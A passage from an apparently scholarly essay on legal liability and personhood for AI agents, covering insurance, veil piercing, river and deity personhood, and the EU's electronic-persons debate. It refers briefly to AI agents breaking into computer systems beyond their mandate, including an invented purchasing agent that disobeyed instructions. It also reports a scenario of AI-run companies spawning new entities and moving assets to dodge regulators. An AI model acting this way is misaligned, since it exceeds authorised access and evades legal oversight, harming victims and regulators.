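Zucca's second concern is that many of these entities would run on the same underlying model, so a fault in it could cause harm through all of them at once. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing 1,000,000 euros of harm. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will very rarely see more than twenty. If they all come from one defect, the insurer will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a billion euros of claims in the remaining year. The average cost is 10 million euros a year in both cases, but an insurer with 20 million euros could usually cover the independent accidents and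 would be bankrupted by the shared defect.

The developer is often best placed to fix such a defect, but Zucca finds that under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. In the abstract, Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells the risk to investors, but regulators require it to keep at least 5% of that risk. Zucca thinks an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe how much safety work it does.

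In the example above, a deployer with 50,000 euros leaves 950,000 euros unpaid after an accident. If the developer had to pay 5% of the unpaid amount, the 5,000-euro precaution would save it only 380 euros. If the developer had to pay the full unpaid amount, the precaution would save it 7,600 euros and would be worth taking.

Zucca also criticises capital rules modelled on insurance regulation, which require companies to hold enough money to survive with 99.5% probability. A shared failure expected once in 300 years can fall outside that standard. A company that made such a failure less likely might still have to hold the same amount of capital, and so would get no reward for the effort.

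### The objection to machine corporations

Hoel and Aguirre object to companies run entirely by AI, which they call machine corporations, on the grounds that nobody inside one can go to prison. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, they argue that such a company would break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine, while a competitor run by humans would also have to consider the risk of jail. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent, because the evidence could be spread across millions of pages of an AI system's reasoning.

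Their main scenario involves thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the US or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group goes to court, moves the assets to other members and forms new companies to hold them. Hoel's own summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), adds that an AI would gain the corporate right to spend money on elections.

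*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) offers the possible reply that governments can dissolve the companies they create, whether or not an AI runs them. This is a good answer for a single company whose assets stay where they are, but a much weaker one for a group that can replace a dissolved company within minutes. Dissolving a company also does nothing for a victim once the company's money is gone.

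Salib and Goldstein (2026), by contrast, argue that AI systems should have basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts. They are concerned with catastrophic conflict. Without such rights, they argue, humans and AI systems would each do best by disempowering the other. Even if they are right, an accident victim would still need the AI system to own enough to pay compensation.

The objection is more convincing for deliberate crime than for accidents. Courts seldom imprison directors over an honest mistake, and a human-run company with 50,000 euros has the same poor incentives as an AI-run one. People hid assets in groups of shell companies long before AI, but AI could make these companies very cheap to operate, since each no longer needs a person to manage it.

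Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who actually controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also propose a national registry connecting each AI agent to a human supervisor. Markovic notes that they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to act as the responsible human. This gap is serious because a paid stand-in could go to prison but would probably be no better able than the company to compensate anyone.

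### Minimum capital

Ordinary minimum capital requirements are far too low to fix the problem. A German GmbH needs 25,000 euros of share capital, a twenty-fifth of what the precaution in the example requires. UK private companies and Delaware LLCs need almost none. A company can also spend its share capital on its business, so the money may be gone by the time an accident happens.

Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would require more. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) argues that a separate company gives damages "a defined target". But claimants can recover from that company only what its assets cover. Nay runs Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the secretary of state who questioned whether an AI agent could form an LLC.

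Each AI company would have one member under the June draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Applicants would have to prove that they and the company had adequate capital, and that they could shut the agent down. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that the member would lose limited liability if it gave the company too little capital or used it for fraud.

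That is a better rule than a fixed minimum, because it gives the member a reason to judge the risk carefully. But the draft admits only organisations to the test, so the member would itself usually be a company with limited liability. A victim who was allowed to claim against the member as well as the first company could still go unpaid if the supervising committee had misjudged the resources either needed. Outsiders would find the committee's judgement hard to check, because the draft would, according to Quinn, exempt many records submitted to regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law.

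### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can pay for a large harm even when the company has few assets, and it can restore the company's incentive to take care. In the example, a policy that covers the full 1,000,000 euros would cost about 10,000 euros a year without the precaution and 2,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The company would save 8,000 euros on its premium by spending 5,000 on the precaution, so it would take the precaution even if it had hardly any assets.

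Insurance encourages the company to take the precaution only if the insurer can tell whether it has done so. If the insurer charges everyone the same, victims still get paid, but the company gains nothing from being careful. The cover must also be high enough. With a limit of 50,000 euros, taking the precaution would lower the premium by only 400 euros, so the company would again have too little reason to take it.

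Compulsory insurance is probably the best of the three remedies for independent accidents. It is less suited to a defect in a widely used model, for the reason Zucca gives, unless the developer or the state backs the insurers. Someone must also stop uninsured agents from operating. Police can check a car's number plate, and AI agents would need something similar, such as the registry that Hoel and Aguirre propose.

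### Lifting the corporate veil

Courts sometimes ignore the separation between a company and its owners, which lawyers call lifting or piercing the corporate veil. English courts rarely do so. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), American asbestos victims tried to enforce a judgment against an English parent company that had sold asbestos in the US through subsidiaries. The Court of Appeal held that a group may use a subsidiary to keep future liabilities away from the parent. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited the doctrine to cases where people use a company to evade a duty they already have. An owner who sets up a company before any accident has no such duty to the future victims.

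American courts are more willing to make a company's owners pay, but *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows the limits. A taxi injured a pedestrian. The company that owned it had two cabs and only the 10,000 dollars of insurance that the law required, and the pedestrian alleged that the same man was behind ten such companies. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him pay personally. Zucca's problem of splitting a business into companies with few assets and the problem of setting compulsory insurance too low are therefore both at least sixty years old.

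German courts can hold owners liable for causing a company's collapse by stripping its assets, but not merely for giving it too little capital from the start. Japan's Supreme Court accepted in 1969 that courts may disregard a company's separate personality when the company is an empty shell or its owner abuses that personality. China has the most useful rule for claimants. Under its revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, a sole shareholder who cannot prove that the company's property is separate from their own is jointly liable for its debts. If a shareholder uses several companies to evade debts and seriously harms creditors, each company can be liable for the others' debts. This liability between companies is close to the combined liability that Zucca recommends, but it requires abuse.

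Lifting the veil does not help claimants against a company with no members, because there is no owner to hold liable. The founder could still be liable for their own carelessness, such as releasing an agent without testing it, because limited liability does not protect people from claims over their own wrongs.

Suppose that, in the invented accident, the trading company had first moved its purchasing agent into a subsidiary with 5,000 euros and kept the other 45,000. If the subsidiary alone is liable for both losses, the private person gets 312.50 euros and the wholesaler 4,687.50. If the trading company had supplied the 5,000 as a secured loan, as Salomon did, both could get nothing. An English court would be unlikely to let them claim the parent's 45,000 just because of this arrangement. A Chinese court would require the parent, as sole shareholder, to prove that it had kept the two companies'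 property separate.

An insurance policy for 320,000 euros would pay both victims in full if the subsidiary were liable to both. But liability insurance covers only what the insured company legally owes, so it would pay the wholesaler only if the legal system allowed its claim for lost profit.

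## Rivers and other natural entities as legal persons

Rivers have become legal persons mainly so that someone can go to court to protect them, whereas companies became legal persons so that people could do business through them. Leibo and colleagues contrast the ship in maritime law, which is liable for harm it causes, with New Zealand's Whanganui River, to which people owe duties of care. A status like the river's is useful to accident victims only if it brings liabilities as well as rights.

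A river cannot act for itself in law, so every grant of legal personhood to one needs humans to act on its behalf. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself, because a legislature can abolish a legal person but not a river. On that view, a victim should ask what the organisation owns, as they would with a company.

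### The Hindu deity and its manager

Indian law recognised deities as legal persons with human managers long before anyone proposed legal personhood for a river. Worshippers gave land, jewels and money to the deity of a temple or household, and the courts treated the deity as the owner. The leading case, *Mullick v Mullick* (1925), began with a quarrel in a Calcutta family over whether one member could move the household idol to his own home during his turn to run the worship. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court for India, held that the idol was a legal person that could sue and be sued. Its manager, called a *shebait*, had powers like those of someone managing a child's estate. Because the managers disagreed with each other, the judges also wanted the deity to have an independent representative in court.

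A Hindu deity's creditors can be paid from the property it owns. Its manager, or *shebait*, can bind that property by borrowing for the genuine needs of worship, and in 1969 India's Supreme Court ruled that the state could tax a deity's income through its *shebaits*. This works because the property already existed and the law needed an owner for it. Rivers have usually become legal persons before receiving any money, if they receive it at all.

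### The Ganges, the Yamuna and the flood victims

The deity cases were among the precedents for a bolder ruling in Uttarakhand, the Himalayan state where the Ganges and the Yamuna rise. A resident named Mohammad Salim had petitioned the state's High Court over mining and stone crushing along the Ganges (Rediff, *SC stays U'khand HC order declaring Ganga, Yamuna as living*, 2017). On 20 March 2017 the court declared both rivers legal persons, with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. The judges thought this necessary to "protect the recognition and the faith of society" (Mandhani, *SC Stays Uttarakhand HC’s Order Declaring Ganga And Yamuna Rivers As Living*, 2017).

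According to Down To Earth, the court treated the rivers as minors and appointed three guardians: the director of the national programme to clean the Ganges, the state's chief secretary (its most senior civil servant) and its advocate general (its chief lawyer). The rivers now had liabilities, but the court had given them no property or budget.

The state government appealed, asking whether people harmed in a flood could sue the chief secretary for damages and whether the state would have to pay (HuffPost India, 2017). The question was practical, since floods in Uttarakhand had killed several thousand people in June 2013. The state also objected that the rivers flow through other states, according to Bar and Bench.

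Personhood alone would probably not have made the rivers liable. A legal person owes compensation only under some rule, such as fault liability, and a river that floods is not at fault. Being a child's guardian does not normally make someone liable for the child's debts either. A court could therefore have told the state that the chief secretary owed nothing personally and that the river had nothing to pay with. But the High Court had not dealt with the point, and judges facing thousands of bereaved families might well have looked for compensation from the government that employed the guardians.

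One activist dismissed the objection, telling Down To Earth that the flood victims had encroached on the flood plain. Encroachment might justify reducing some victims' compensation, but it doesn't settle who would pay the others.

The Supreme Court suspended the ruling pending appeal on 7 July 2017. It does not appear to have given a final judgment since, so the question about floods remains undecided. Other Indian judges have nonetheless made similar declarations, including one for Sukhna Lake in Chandigarh in 2020.

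### The Atrato and the Mar Menor

Colombia's Constitutional Court had already declared the Atrato River a "subject of rights" in November 2016. A human rights organisation had brought the case on behalf of riverside communities that illegal mining was poisoning with mercury. The court mainly ordered public authorities to clean up the river and stop the mining, but it also ordered the government and the communities to choose guardians for the river. The government chose its environment ministry, and the communities set up a body of fourteen people. The river received no property, so it has no assets to pay a claim, and no special rule makes it liable for one.

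Spain's Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon in the region of Murcia, became a legal person when parliament adopted a citizens' initiative. *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre* (BOE, 2022) gives the lagoon and its basin the right to exist and to be protected, conserved and restored. Anyone may sue in the lagoon's name, and a claimant who wins recovers the full cost of the lawsuit. A committee of officials and residents, a monitoring commission and a scientific committee act as the lagoon's guardians. Anyone who violates the lagoon's rights is liable, but no clause covers harm for which the lagoon itself might be liable.

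The government filled in some of the practical details in *Real Decreto 90/2025, de 11 de febrero* (BOE, 2025). The guardians can hire staff, sign contracts, make payments and obtain a tax number in the lagoon's name. Their money comes from grants, donations and income from the lagoon's assets and activities. According to Serrano de Nicolás (2025), in *Personalidad jurídica de la laguna del Mar Menor y derechos conexos*, the lagoon owns neither the land nor the water, and it can be liable only for the management of its economic assets. On that reading, someone could sue the lagoon for an unpaid invoice but not for flooding their house.

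Spain's Tribunal Constitucional upheld the law in *Sentencia 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024* (2024), with five of its twelve judges dissenting. The government's lawyer had argued that the lagoon was obviously a public body and that its liabilities would follow from general law. The majority observed that the law does not specify whether the lagoon is a public or a private person, but did not settle the question. The dissenters thought this made the law too uncertain to stand. They also feared that the rights of natural areas might stop people from altering ravines to prevent a flood disaster, a different concern about floods from Uttarakhand's.

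Three months later the decree placed the guardians under private law, although the government's lawyer had argued for public status. Lozano Cutanda (2025) points out in *La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor* that the Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended amending the law first to define what kind of person the lagoon is. Whether that person is public or private could decide a victim's claim. Spanish public authorities must generally compensate people for harm from public services even without fault, except in cases such as force majeure, while a private person usually pays only if they were at fault.

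### What the Whanganui could be liable for

New Zealand's law is the best test of whether these grants of personhood fail to provide for victims, because its drafters addressed liability. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled claims that Māori along the river had pursued since the 1870s. It recognises the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a living whole called Te Awa Tupua, and makes it a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities" of one.

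Two people act for the river in an office called Te Pou Tupua. The *iwi* (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. They must meet the river's liabilities on its behalf, but they aren't personally liable for what they do in good faith as part of the job.

The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown (the New Zealand state), but not the water, the fish or the structures on the bed. Its guardians cannot sell, give away or mortgage that land, though they can lease it for less than 35 years. The ban does not cover the gravel and sand. The settlement also contributed 30 million New Zealand dollars to a fund for the river's health, according to the NZ Herald.

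For the land that came from the Crown, the Act excludes four types of liability:

- cleaning up contamination from the time when the Crown held the land;
- structures that were already on the bed;
- activities that already had authorisation;
- public access to the river and use of it, including navigation.

The Crown keeps its existing liabilities for old contamination, structures and activities. If an old jetty breaks loose and damages a boat, for example, the boat's owner cannot recover from the river and would have to claim against the jetty's owner or perhaps the Crown. Liability for physical injuries matters less in New Zealand than it would elsewhere, because a public scheme compensates people for accidental injury without proof of fault and bars most lawsuits over it.

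The river could still be liable for new decisions. Suppose its guardians carelessly allowed someone to dig gravel from the bed, and a neighbour's land collapsed. The neighbour could sue the river but might have trouble collecting, because the ban on transferring the bed would probably prevent a forced sale and the guardians must distribute the Crown's contribution to the fund through competitive grants. They have more freedom with the income it earns and with money from other sources. At a return of 4%, 30 million dollars would earn 1.2 million a year.

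If the guardians cannot meet a liability connected with this land, they must notify two ministers and the trustees who represent the Whanganui *iwi*. The ministers and trustees must consider any proposals the guardians make for dealing with the liability and may agree to help, but they are not obliged to pay.

The New Zealand Act addresses liability by setting out who is responsible for earlier problems and protecting guardians who act honestly. It does much less for someone with a large new claim, who would depend on the river's spare funds or on a political decision to help.

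### Rabbits, salamanders and dolphins

Courts in Japan and South Korea have refused to let animals sue, which weakens the claim that East Asian cultures are especially open to non-human persons. In 1995, opponents of planned golf courses on the Japanese island of Amami Oshima sued to cancel the permits and named the Amami rabbit and several birds among the claimants. The Kagoshima District Court would not accept animals as parties. In January 2001 it also dismissed the human claimants' case because they lacked a sufficient legal interest of their own. But the judges accepted that the suit raised the difficult and unavoidable question of whether the law should continue to protect only the interests of humans and organisations.

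South Korea's Supreme Court reached a similar result in June 2006. Environmentalists trying to stop a high-speed railway tunnel through Cheonseongsan, a mountain in the south-east, had named its salamanders as a claimant. The court held that a salamander could not be a party because no statute or customary rule gave natural objects that capacity.

That reasoning left the matter to the legislature, where campaigners on the South Korean island of Jeju have since pursued it. According to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Jeju Island (South Korea) Law*, members of the National Assembly received a bill in December 2024 that would amend Jeju's special statute to make the island's Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins "eco-legal entities". About 120 of the dolphins remain, and their status was still under debate in May 2026 (Jeong, 2026).

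The aim is much the same as for the rivers. One campaigner said in Species Unite's *Dolphins could soon have legal rights in South Korea* that organisations could sue on the dolphins' behalf when a person or company threatened them. Responding to concerns about local fishing, a supporter told Economist Korea that the bill provides compensation for economic loss resulting from the new status. That would cover losses caused by a government decision, but not damage that a dolphin did to a boat.

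### A guardian for an AI agent

A river needs a guardian because it cannot act in court. An AI agent can already draft a legal argument, so a guardian would help victims mainly by controlling the agent and paying for its mistakes. River guardians have a duty to protect the river, not to control it or pay for the harm it causes, and New Zealand shields them from personal liability so that suitable people will accept the role.

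Parents are a better model. In German law, a parent who fails to supervise a young child properly must usually pay for the harm the child does. A lawmaker could impose a similar duty on the deployer of an AI agent, but the victim would then be suing the deployer for its own carelessness, so the agent would not need to be a legal person.

Guardians can also resign, as the president and secretary of the Mar Menor's committee of representatives did within months of its starting work, according to Murcia Today's *Resignations shake newly formed Mar Menor oversight committee*. Such a vacancy may be riskier for an AI agent than for a lagoon, because the agent might continue trading without a supervisor until a replacement is found.

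In the invented accident, the purchasing agent could have a status like the Whanganui's, with the trading company as its guardian. If the agent were solely liable and the company had acted in good faith, neither victim could recover anything from the company's 50,000 euros. An endowment like a Hindu deity's would serve the victims better. If the agent had 320,000 euros in its own name, with no restriction on using the money for damages, both victims could recover in full, provided the law recognised both claims.

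## The European Union's debate on electronic persons

The European Parliament considered giving robots legal personhood and a fund to pay claims, an arrangement much like a Hindu deity's endowment. The idea came from its legal affairs committee, which set up a working group on robotics in 2015, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study written for the committee. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, led the work. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. The Commission may refuse if it gives reasons.

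### The draft of 2016

The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) listed measures for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund. Another measure would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to pay for damage they caused. The fund could take in investments, donations and payments for the robot's work, so a robot that earned money could build up assets for victims to claim.

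In return, manufacturers, owners and users would get limited liability. Victims could claim for property damage only up to the value of the fund, but this cap would not cover other types of damage. Delvaux presumably wanted to protect people with physical injuries. In the invented accident, however, if a court counted the lost data as property and the wholesaler's lost profit as another type of damage, the cap would oddly apply to the private person's 20,000 euros but not to the wholesaler's 300,000.

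Manufacturers were not eager for electronic personhood, although critics later said it would benefit them. Fortune (2016) reported that VDMA, a German industry association whose members included Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, thought the proposals too complicated and too early.

### Paragraph 59(f)

The European Parliament adopted a more cautious text on 16 February 2017. Paragraph 59(f) of this text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), suggested that the Commission study a special status for robots as a long-term option. The most sophisticated robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might apply where robots made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with other people.

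Sources give different counts for the vote, though all show a large majority in favour. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) and CMS's *Do robots have rights?* both give 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its legislative database, gives 451, 138 and 20.

The Parliament removed the draft's reference to robots' rights. It also removed the robot's earnings from the fund, which left an incomplete clause in which the fund would "not only" compensate victims. Under the draft, other parties should bear less responsibility the more autonomous a robot was, but under the final text, whoever had trained the robot should bear more. The Parliament added that, for the time being, a human and not a robot must be responsible.

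Paragraph 59(f) was the last of six options. The others included compulsory insurance for some categories of robot, a compensation fund, a register, and limited liability for people who paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance. All of these could work without making the robot a person.

The Parliament also defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support". On an ordinary reading, this excludes an AI agent that exists only as software, so the purchasing agent in the hypothetical accident could not have become an electronic person.

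*Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) summarises the debate the day before the vote. Delvaux stressed that robots are not human and that nobody was proposing to treat them as such. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, objected to both strict liability and electronic personhood because they would shift responsibility away from the people who use robots. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, replied that the Commission was reviewing its product liability rules and consulting on who should be liable for autonomous systems.

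### The case for a new status

The Parliament's main argument concerned harm that nobody could have foreseen. Fault liability works when the harm can be traced to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from its own experience may do something its maker and owner had no reason to expect, in which case neither is at fault. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products did not require fault, but the victim had to prove a defect, and a robot can act unexpectedly without being defective.

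Strict liability could fill this gap without a new type of person. The Parliament acknowledged in the same resolution that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot did. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, compared robots to pets in an interview with Gizmodo, noting that a cat also acts autonomously but "we do not hold the cat legally responsible". Even under fault liability, courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, a deployer would have trouble arguing that another was unforeseeable.

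Supporters also wanted to give victims a single defendant. A robot's manufacturer, programmer, trainer and owner might each blame the others, and a victim may not be able to afford to find out who is right. An electronic person with a registration number and a fund would spare the victim that search. But registration and insurance can do the same without legal personhood. Cars have number plates and insurers, and EU law already lets the victim of a road accident claim directly from the insurer.

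### The open letter of 2018

In spring 2018, experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics wrote to the Commission opposing electronic personhood. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer who had written the 2016 study for the legal affairs committee, drafted the letter. Gizmodo reported 156 signatories. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a Utrecht academic who signed the letter, reports 257 by June. According to Euronews (2018), the signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

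They objected on technical grounds that the Parliament had been misled by science fiction and sensational news. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their complaint of "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". The complaint was fair for robots in 2018, but it is now the most outdated part of the letter. AI agents now carry out long tasks without supervision, and some have broken into computer systems that their developers never meant them to enter. Arguments against personhood therefore need to hold for capable systems too.

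The signatories also considered the existing models of legal status. Robots with the status of natural persons would have human rights such as dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of humans. Robots with the status of companies would need humans to represent and direct them. A trust would also need a human trustee, and the signatories thought this model would be complicated and would not solve the liability problem.

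The human rights objection addressed something the Parliament had not proposed. Delvaux replied that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the issues, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. A legislature can create a legal person with a few duties and no human rights, as it does with companies. The comparison with companies is more useful because it raises the question of who would represent the robot in court and manage its money. But that question doesn't rule out a new status either, because a statute could require a human representative, as New Zealand's does for the Whanganui River.

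Critics had a stronger argument that the status could shield manufacturers. Darling told Gizmodo that it "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". The Parliament had given them grounds for concern by asking the Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers who paid into a fund. A manufacturer that can lose only a small contribution has as little incentive to take care as a company with few assets. The objection would be much weaker if the electronic person were liable in addition to the manufacturer, because victims would have another source of compensation and could still claim against the manufacturer.

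RENFORCE Blog adds that deciding whether a robot is autonomous enough to qualify would be difficult in practice. The Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take and implement decisions without outside control, but even a very simple program can be said to take decisions by following rules. Unless a register settled the question in advance, victims might have to argue about the robot's status before they knew whom to sue.

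### The expert group's answer

The Commission asked the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies to examine the problem. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. It thought that existing persons could generally be held responsible for the risks, and that where they could not, new rules for those persons would be better than a new category of person. The group took no position on whether an AI system might sit on a company's board.

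The experts thought an electronic person would not need human rights and could, in theory, have only duties. But like Chesterman, they thought it would need money of its own, and the amount would in effect cap its liability. Victims with larger claims would try to make the people behind it pay, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil".

They too used the example of a self-driving car that was liable in place of its operator. They argued that even if the car had enough money to pay the compensation already provided by existing liability and insurance rules, making it a person would be a formality.

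Suppose the purchasing agent were an electronic person with a fund of 100,000 euros and were solely liable for both losses. The private person would get 6,250 euros and the wholesaler 93,750, leaving 220,000 unpaid. Together they would still get twice what they could get from the trading company, so the experts were too quick to assume that an adequate fund changes nothing. Such a fund helps victims when whoever would otherwise be liable has less money than the fund, or when nobody would otherwise be liable. But a legislature could require the company to set aside the same 100,000 euros for victims without making the agent a person.

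The experts preferred to make the operator strictly liable for technology, such as delivery robots and drones, that could typically cause significant harm in public places. They defined the operator as the person who controls the risk of the activity and benefits from it. This could be the "frontend" operator, who decides when to use the system, or the "backend" operator, who continuously defines its features and supports it. If a system had both, the one with more control over the risk would be liable.

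An AI purchasing agent would probably not count, because the experts were thinking of moving machines. For systems that do the work of a human helper, they proposed extending vicarious liability by analogy, so that a company should be liable for a system if it would be liable for an employee who did the same thing. Courts would compare the system with a human helper until such systems outperformed humans, and then with other available technology.

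The experts also thought that destroying data should sometimes lead to liability, for example when it interfered with a property right in the device that stored the data. The private person in the hypothetical accident could rely on that rule. The wholesaler would find it harder to get compensation, because the experts left differences over pure economic loss largely to national law.

### The Parliament changes its mind

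On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament followed the experts on personhood. In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), it declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary because harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. A resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day also rejected legal personality for AI, according to Lexgo.

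This time the Parliament attached a complete draft regulation, which covered software as well as robots. Operators of high-risk systems on an official list would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. The draft capped compensation at two million euros for death or injury and one million for property damage and certain other losses. The Parliament had dropped the idea of a general compensation fund and opposed using public money at EU level to fill gaps in insurance.

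For all other systems, the law would presume that the operator was at fault. Operators could rebut the presumption by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every available update. They could not escape liability merely by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. If an outsider had tampered with the system and could not be found or could not pay, the operator would have to pay instead.

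The draft did not fully close the gap that had worried the Parliament in 2017. A careful operator of an ordinary system could still prove that it had done everything required, and the victim of an unforeseeable act would then get nothing from that operator. The legal scholars Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo warned in 2021 that the expert group's approach of separating high-risk from low-risk applications could create legal uncertainty.

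In the invented accident, the purchasing agent would probably count as an ordinary system. If the trading company had failed to monitor it and the court treated the data as property, the private person could recover 20,000 euros. The wholesaler would probably recover nothing, because the draft covered property damage and some harm to personal interests but not lost profit by itself.

The developer might also have been liable as a backend operator if it was continuously running and updating the model. The Parliament wanted operators to be jointly liable, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. That would have helped the private person more than electronic personhood would have, because the developer had money. However, if the developer already counted as a producer under product liability law, the draft applied that law instead.

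### Partial legal capacity

Some German scholars think the choice between full personhood and none is too narrow. Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, proposed in 2018 that software agents have *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. German law already uses this idea. An unborn child, for example, does not yet have general legal capacity but can inherit if it is later born alive.

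Teubner stops short of full personhood because software agents normally act for someone else. They have no business of their own and no need to own property, so the law only has to recognise them as capable of acting for a principal, the human or company that gets the benefits and bears the liabilities.

In contract law, this would let an agent make binding statements on its principal's behalf. German law already allows children aged seven or older to do this, although they generally cannot make burdensome contracts for themselves without a parent's consent. The child risks little because the contract binds the principal. If the purchasing agent ordered 10,000 euros of stock within its authority, the trading company, not the agent, would owe the price.

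German courts can often reach the same result without a new status. In a 2012 case about an airline's automated booking system, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that the person using a computer system makes the statement, not the system. Teubner considers this a fiction once software chooses the supplier and negotiates the terms itself. But the fiction is workable and already makes the deployer responsible. Partial capacity would matter more when the agent exceeded its authority. A human representative who does this can be personally liable to the other party, but an agent without assets could not pay, so the law would still need a rule about when the principal must pay.

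For accidents, Teubner would make the principal liable for the software's wrongful act as if a human helper had committed it. This is stricter than the ordinary German rule on employees, because the principal could not avoid liability by showing careful selection and supervision. Jan-Erik Schirmer, another German scholar, supports a similar status and describes software agents as sophisticated servants.

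In the invented accident, partial capacity would matter most if the trading company had been careful, because under fault liability it might then owe nothing. Under Teubner's rule, a court would ask whether a human buyer who broke into the same systems would have acted wrongfully, and whether the agent was doing the company's work at the time. The company would not automatically escape liability because the agent had disobeyed instructions. If the company were liable, the private person could recover the full 20,000 euros if the law refused the wholesaler's claim, or 3,125 euros if it allowed both claims. The agent would contribute nothing, so the company's 50,000 euros would remain the limit.

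The expert group's analogy with human helpers leads to almost the same result. Teubner replies that a principal can be liable for a helper's wrong only if the helper is legally capable of committing one. A judge applying an existing civil code might need that reasoning, but a legislature wouldn't, because it could enact a rule making deployers liable for certain acts of their software.

### Novelli's functional case

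In 2022, Claudio Novelli defended a broader status on functional grounds. He argued that the law should decide whether to grant personhood based on what it would achieve, so an AI system would not need consciousness or moral worth to qualify. In his view, the main benefit would be a better distribution of the cost of unpredictable harm, which would protect victims while preserving incentives to develop the technology.

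The proposed status could allow an AI system to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Novelli's AI person could therefore have its own assets, unlike Teubner's agent. Such a status suits the civil-law tradition, in which legislatures define the types of legal person and can attach conditions to each. For instance, a statute might grant the status only to registered systems with a minimum fund.

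Setting the size of the fund is hard. A limit on liability can encourage investment because developers know the most they can lose, but any harm above the limit falls on the victims. Requiring a larger fund protects victims better but makes the limit less valuable to developers. Compulsory insurance involves the same trade-off but does not require deciding how an AI system owns property and who represents it in court.

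### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission's approach was more modest than any of these proposals. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside what became the 2024 Product Liability Directive. The AI directive would have kept fault liability and made fault easier to prove. It would not have given AI legal personhood or imposed on operators the strict liability that the Parliament had requested.

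Under the directive, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. If the company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If a victim could show carelessness but not how it had affected the system's behaviour, the court would have presumed that link under certain conditions, unless the defendant disproved it. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

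The private person in the hypothetical accident would still have had to show that the trading company or the developer was careless. If the trading company had ignored warnings that its agent was probing outside systems, for example, the presumption could have linked that failure to the break-in. If both companies had been careful, the victims would have recovered nothing under the directive.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it did so later that year. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" among the EU institutions and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. At the time, the Commission was trying to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Axel Voss, the German conservative who had led the Parliament's work on the 2020 resolution, objected that the withdrawal would create legal uncertainty and favour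 large technology companies.

Bertolini returned to the subject in a July 2025 study for the legal affairs committee, which recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. This would probably not help people harmed by an AI purchasing agent, which is unlikely to count as high-risk. They would have to rely on national liability law and the new product liability rules.

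## France, Germany and the new EU product liability rules

The EU's new product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. National law governs whatever they leave out, and it differs even between civil-law countries. A French court might order a careful company to compensate a stranger for profits lost because of its AI agent, but a German court almost certainly would not.

### France: things in one's keeping

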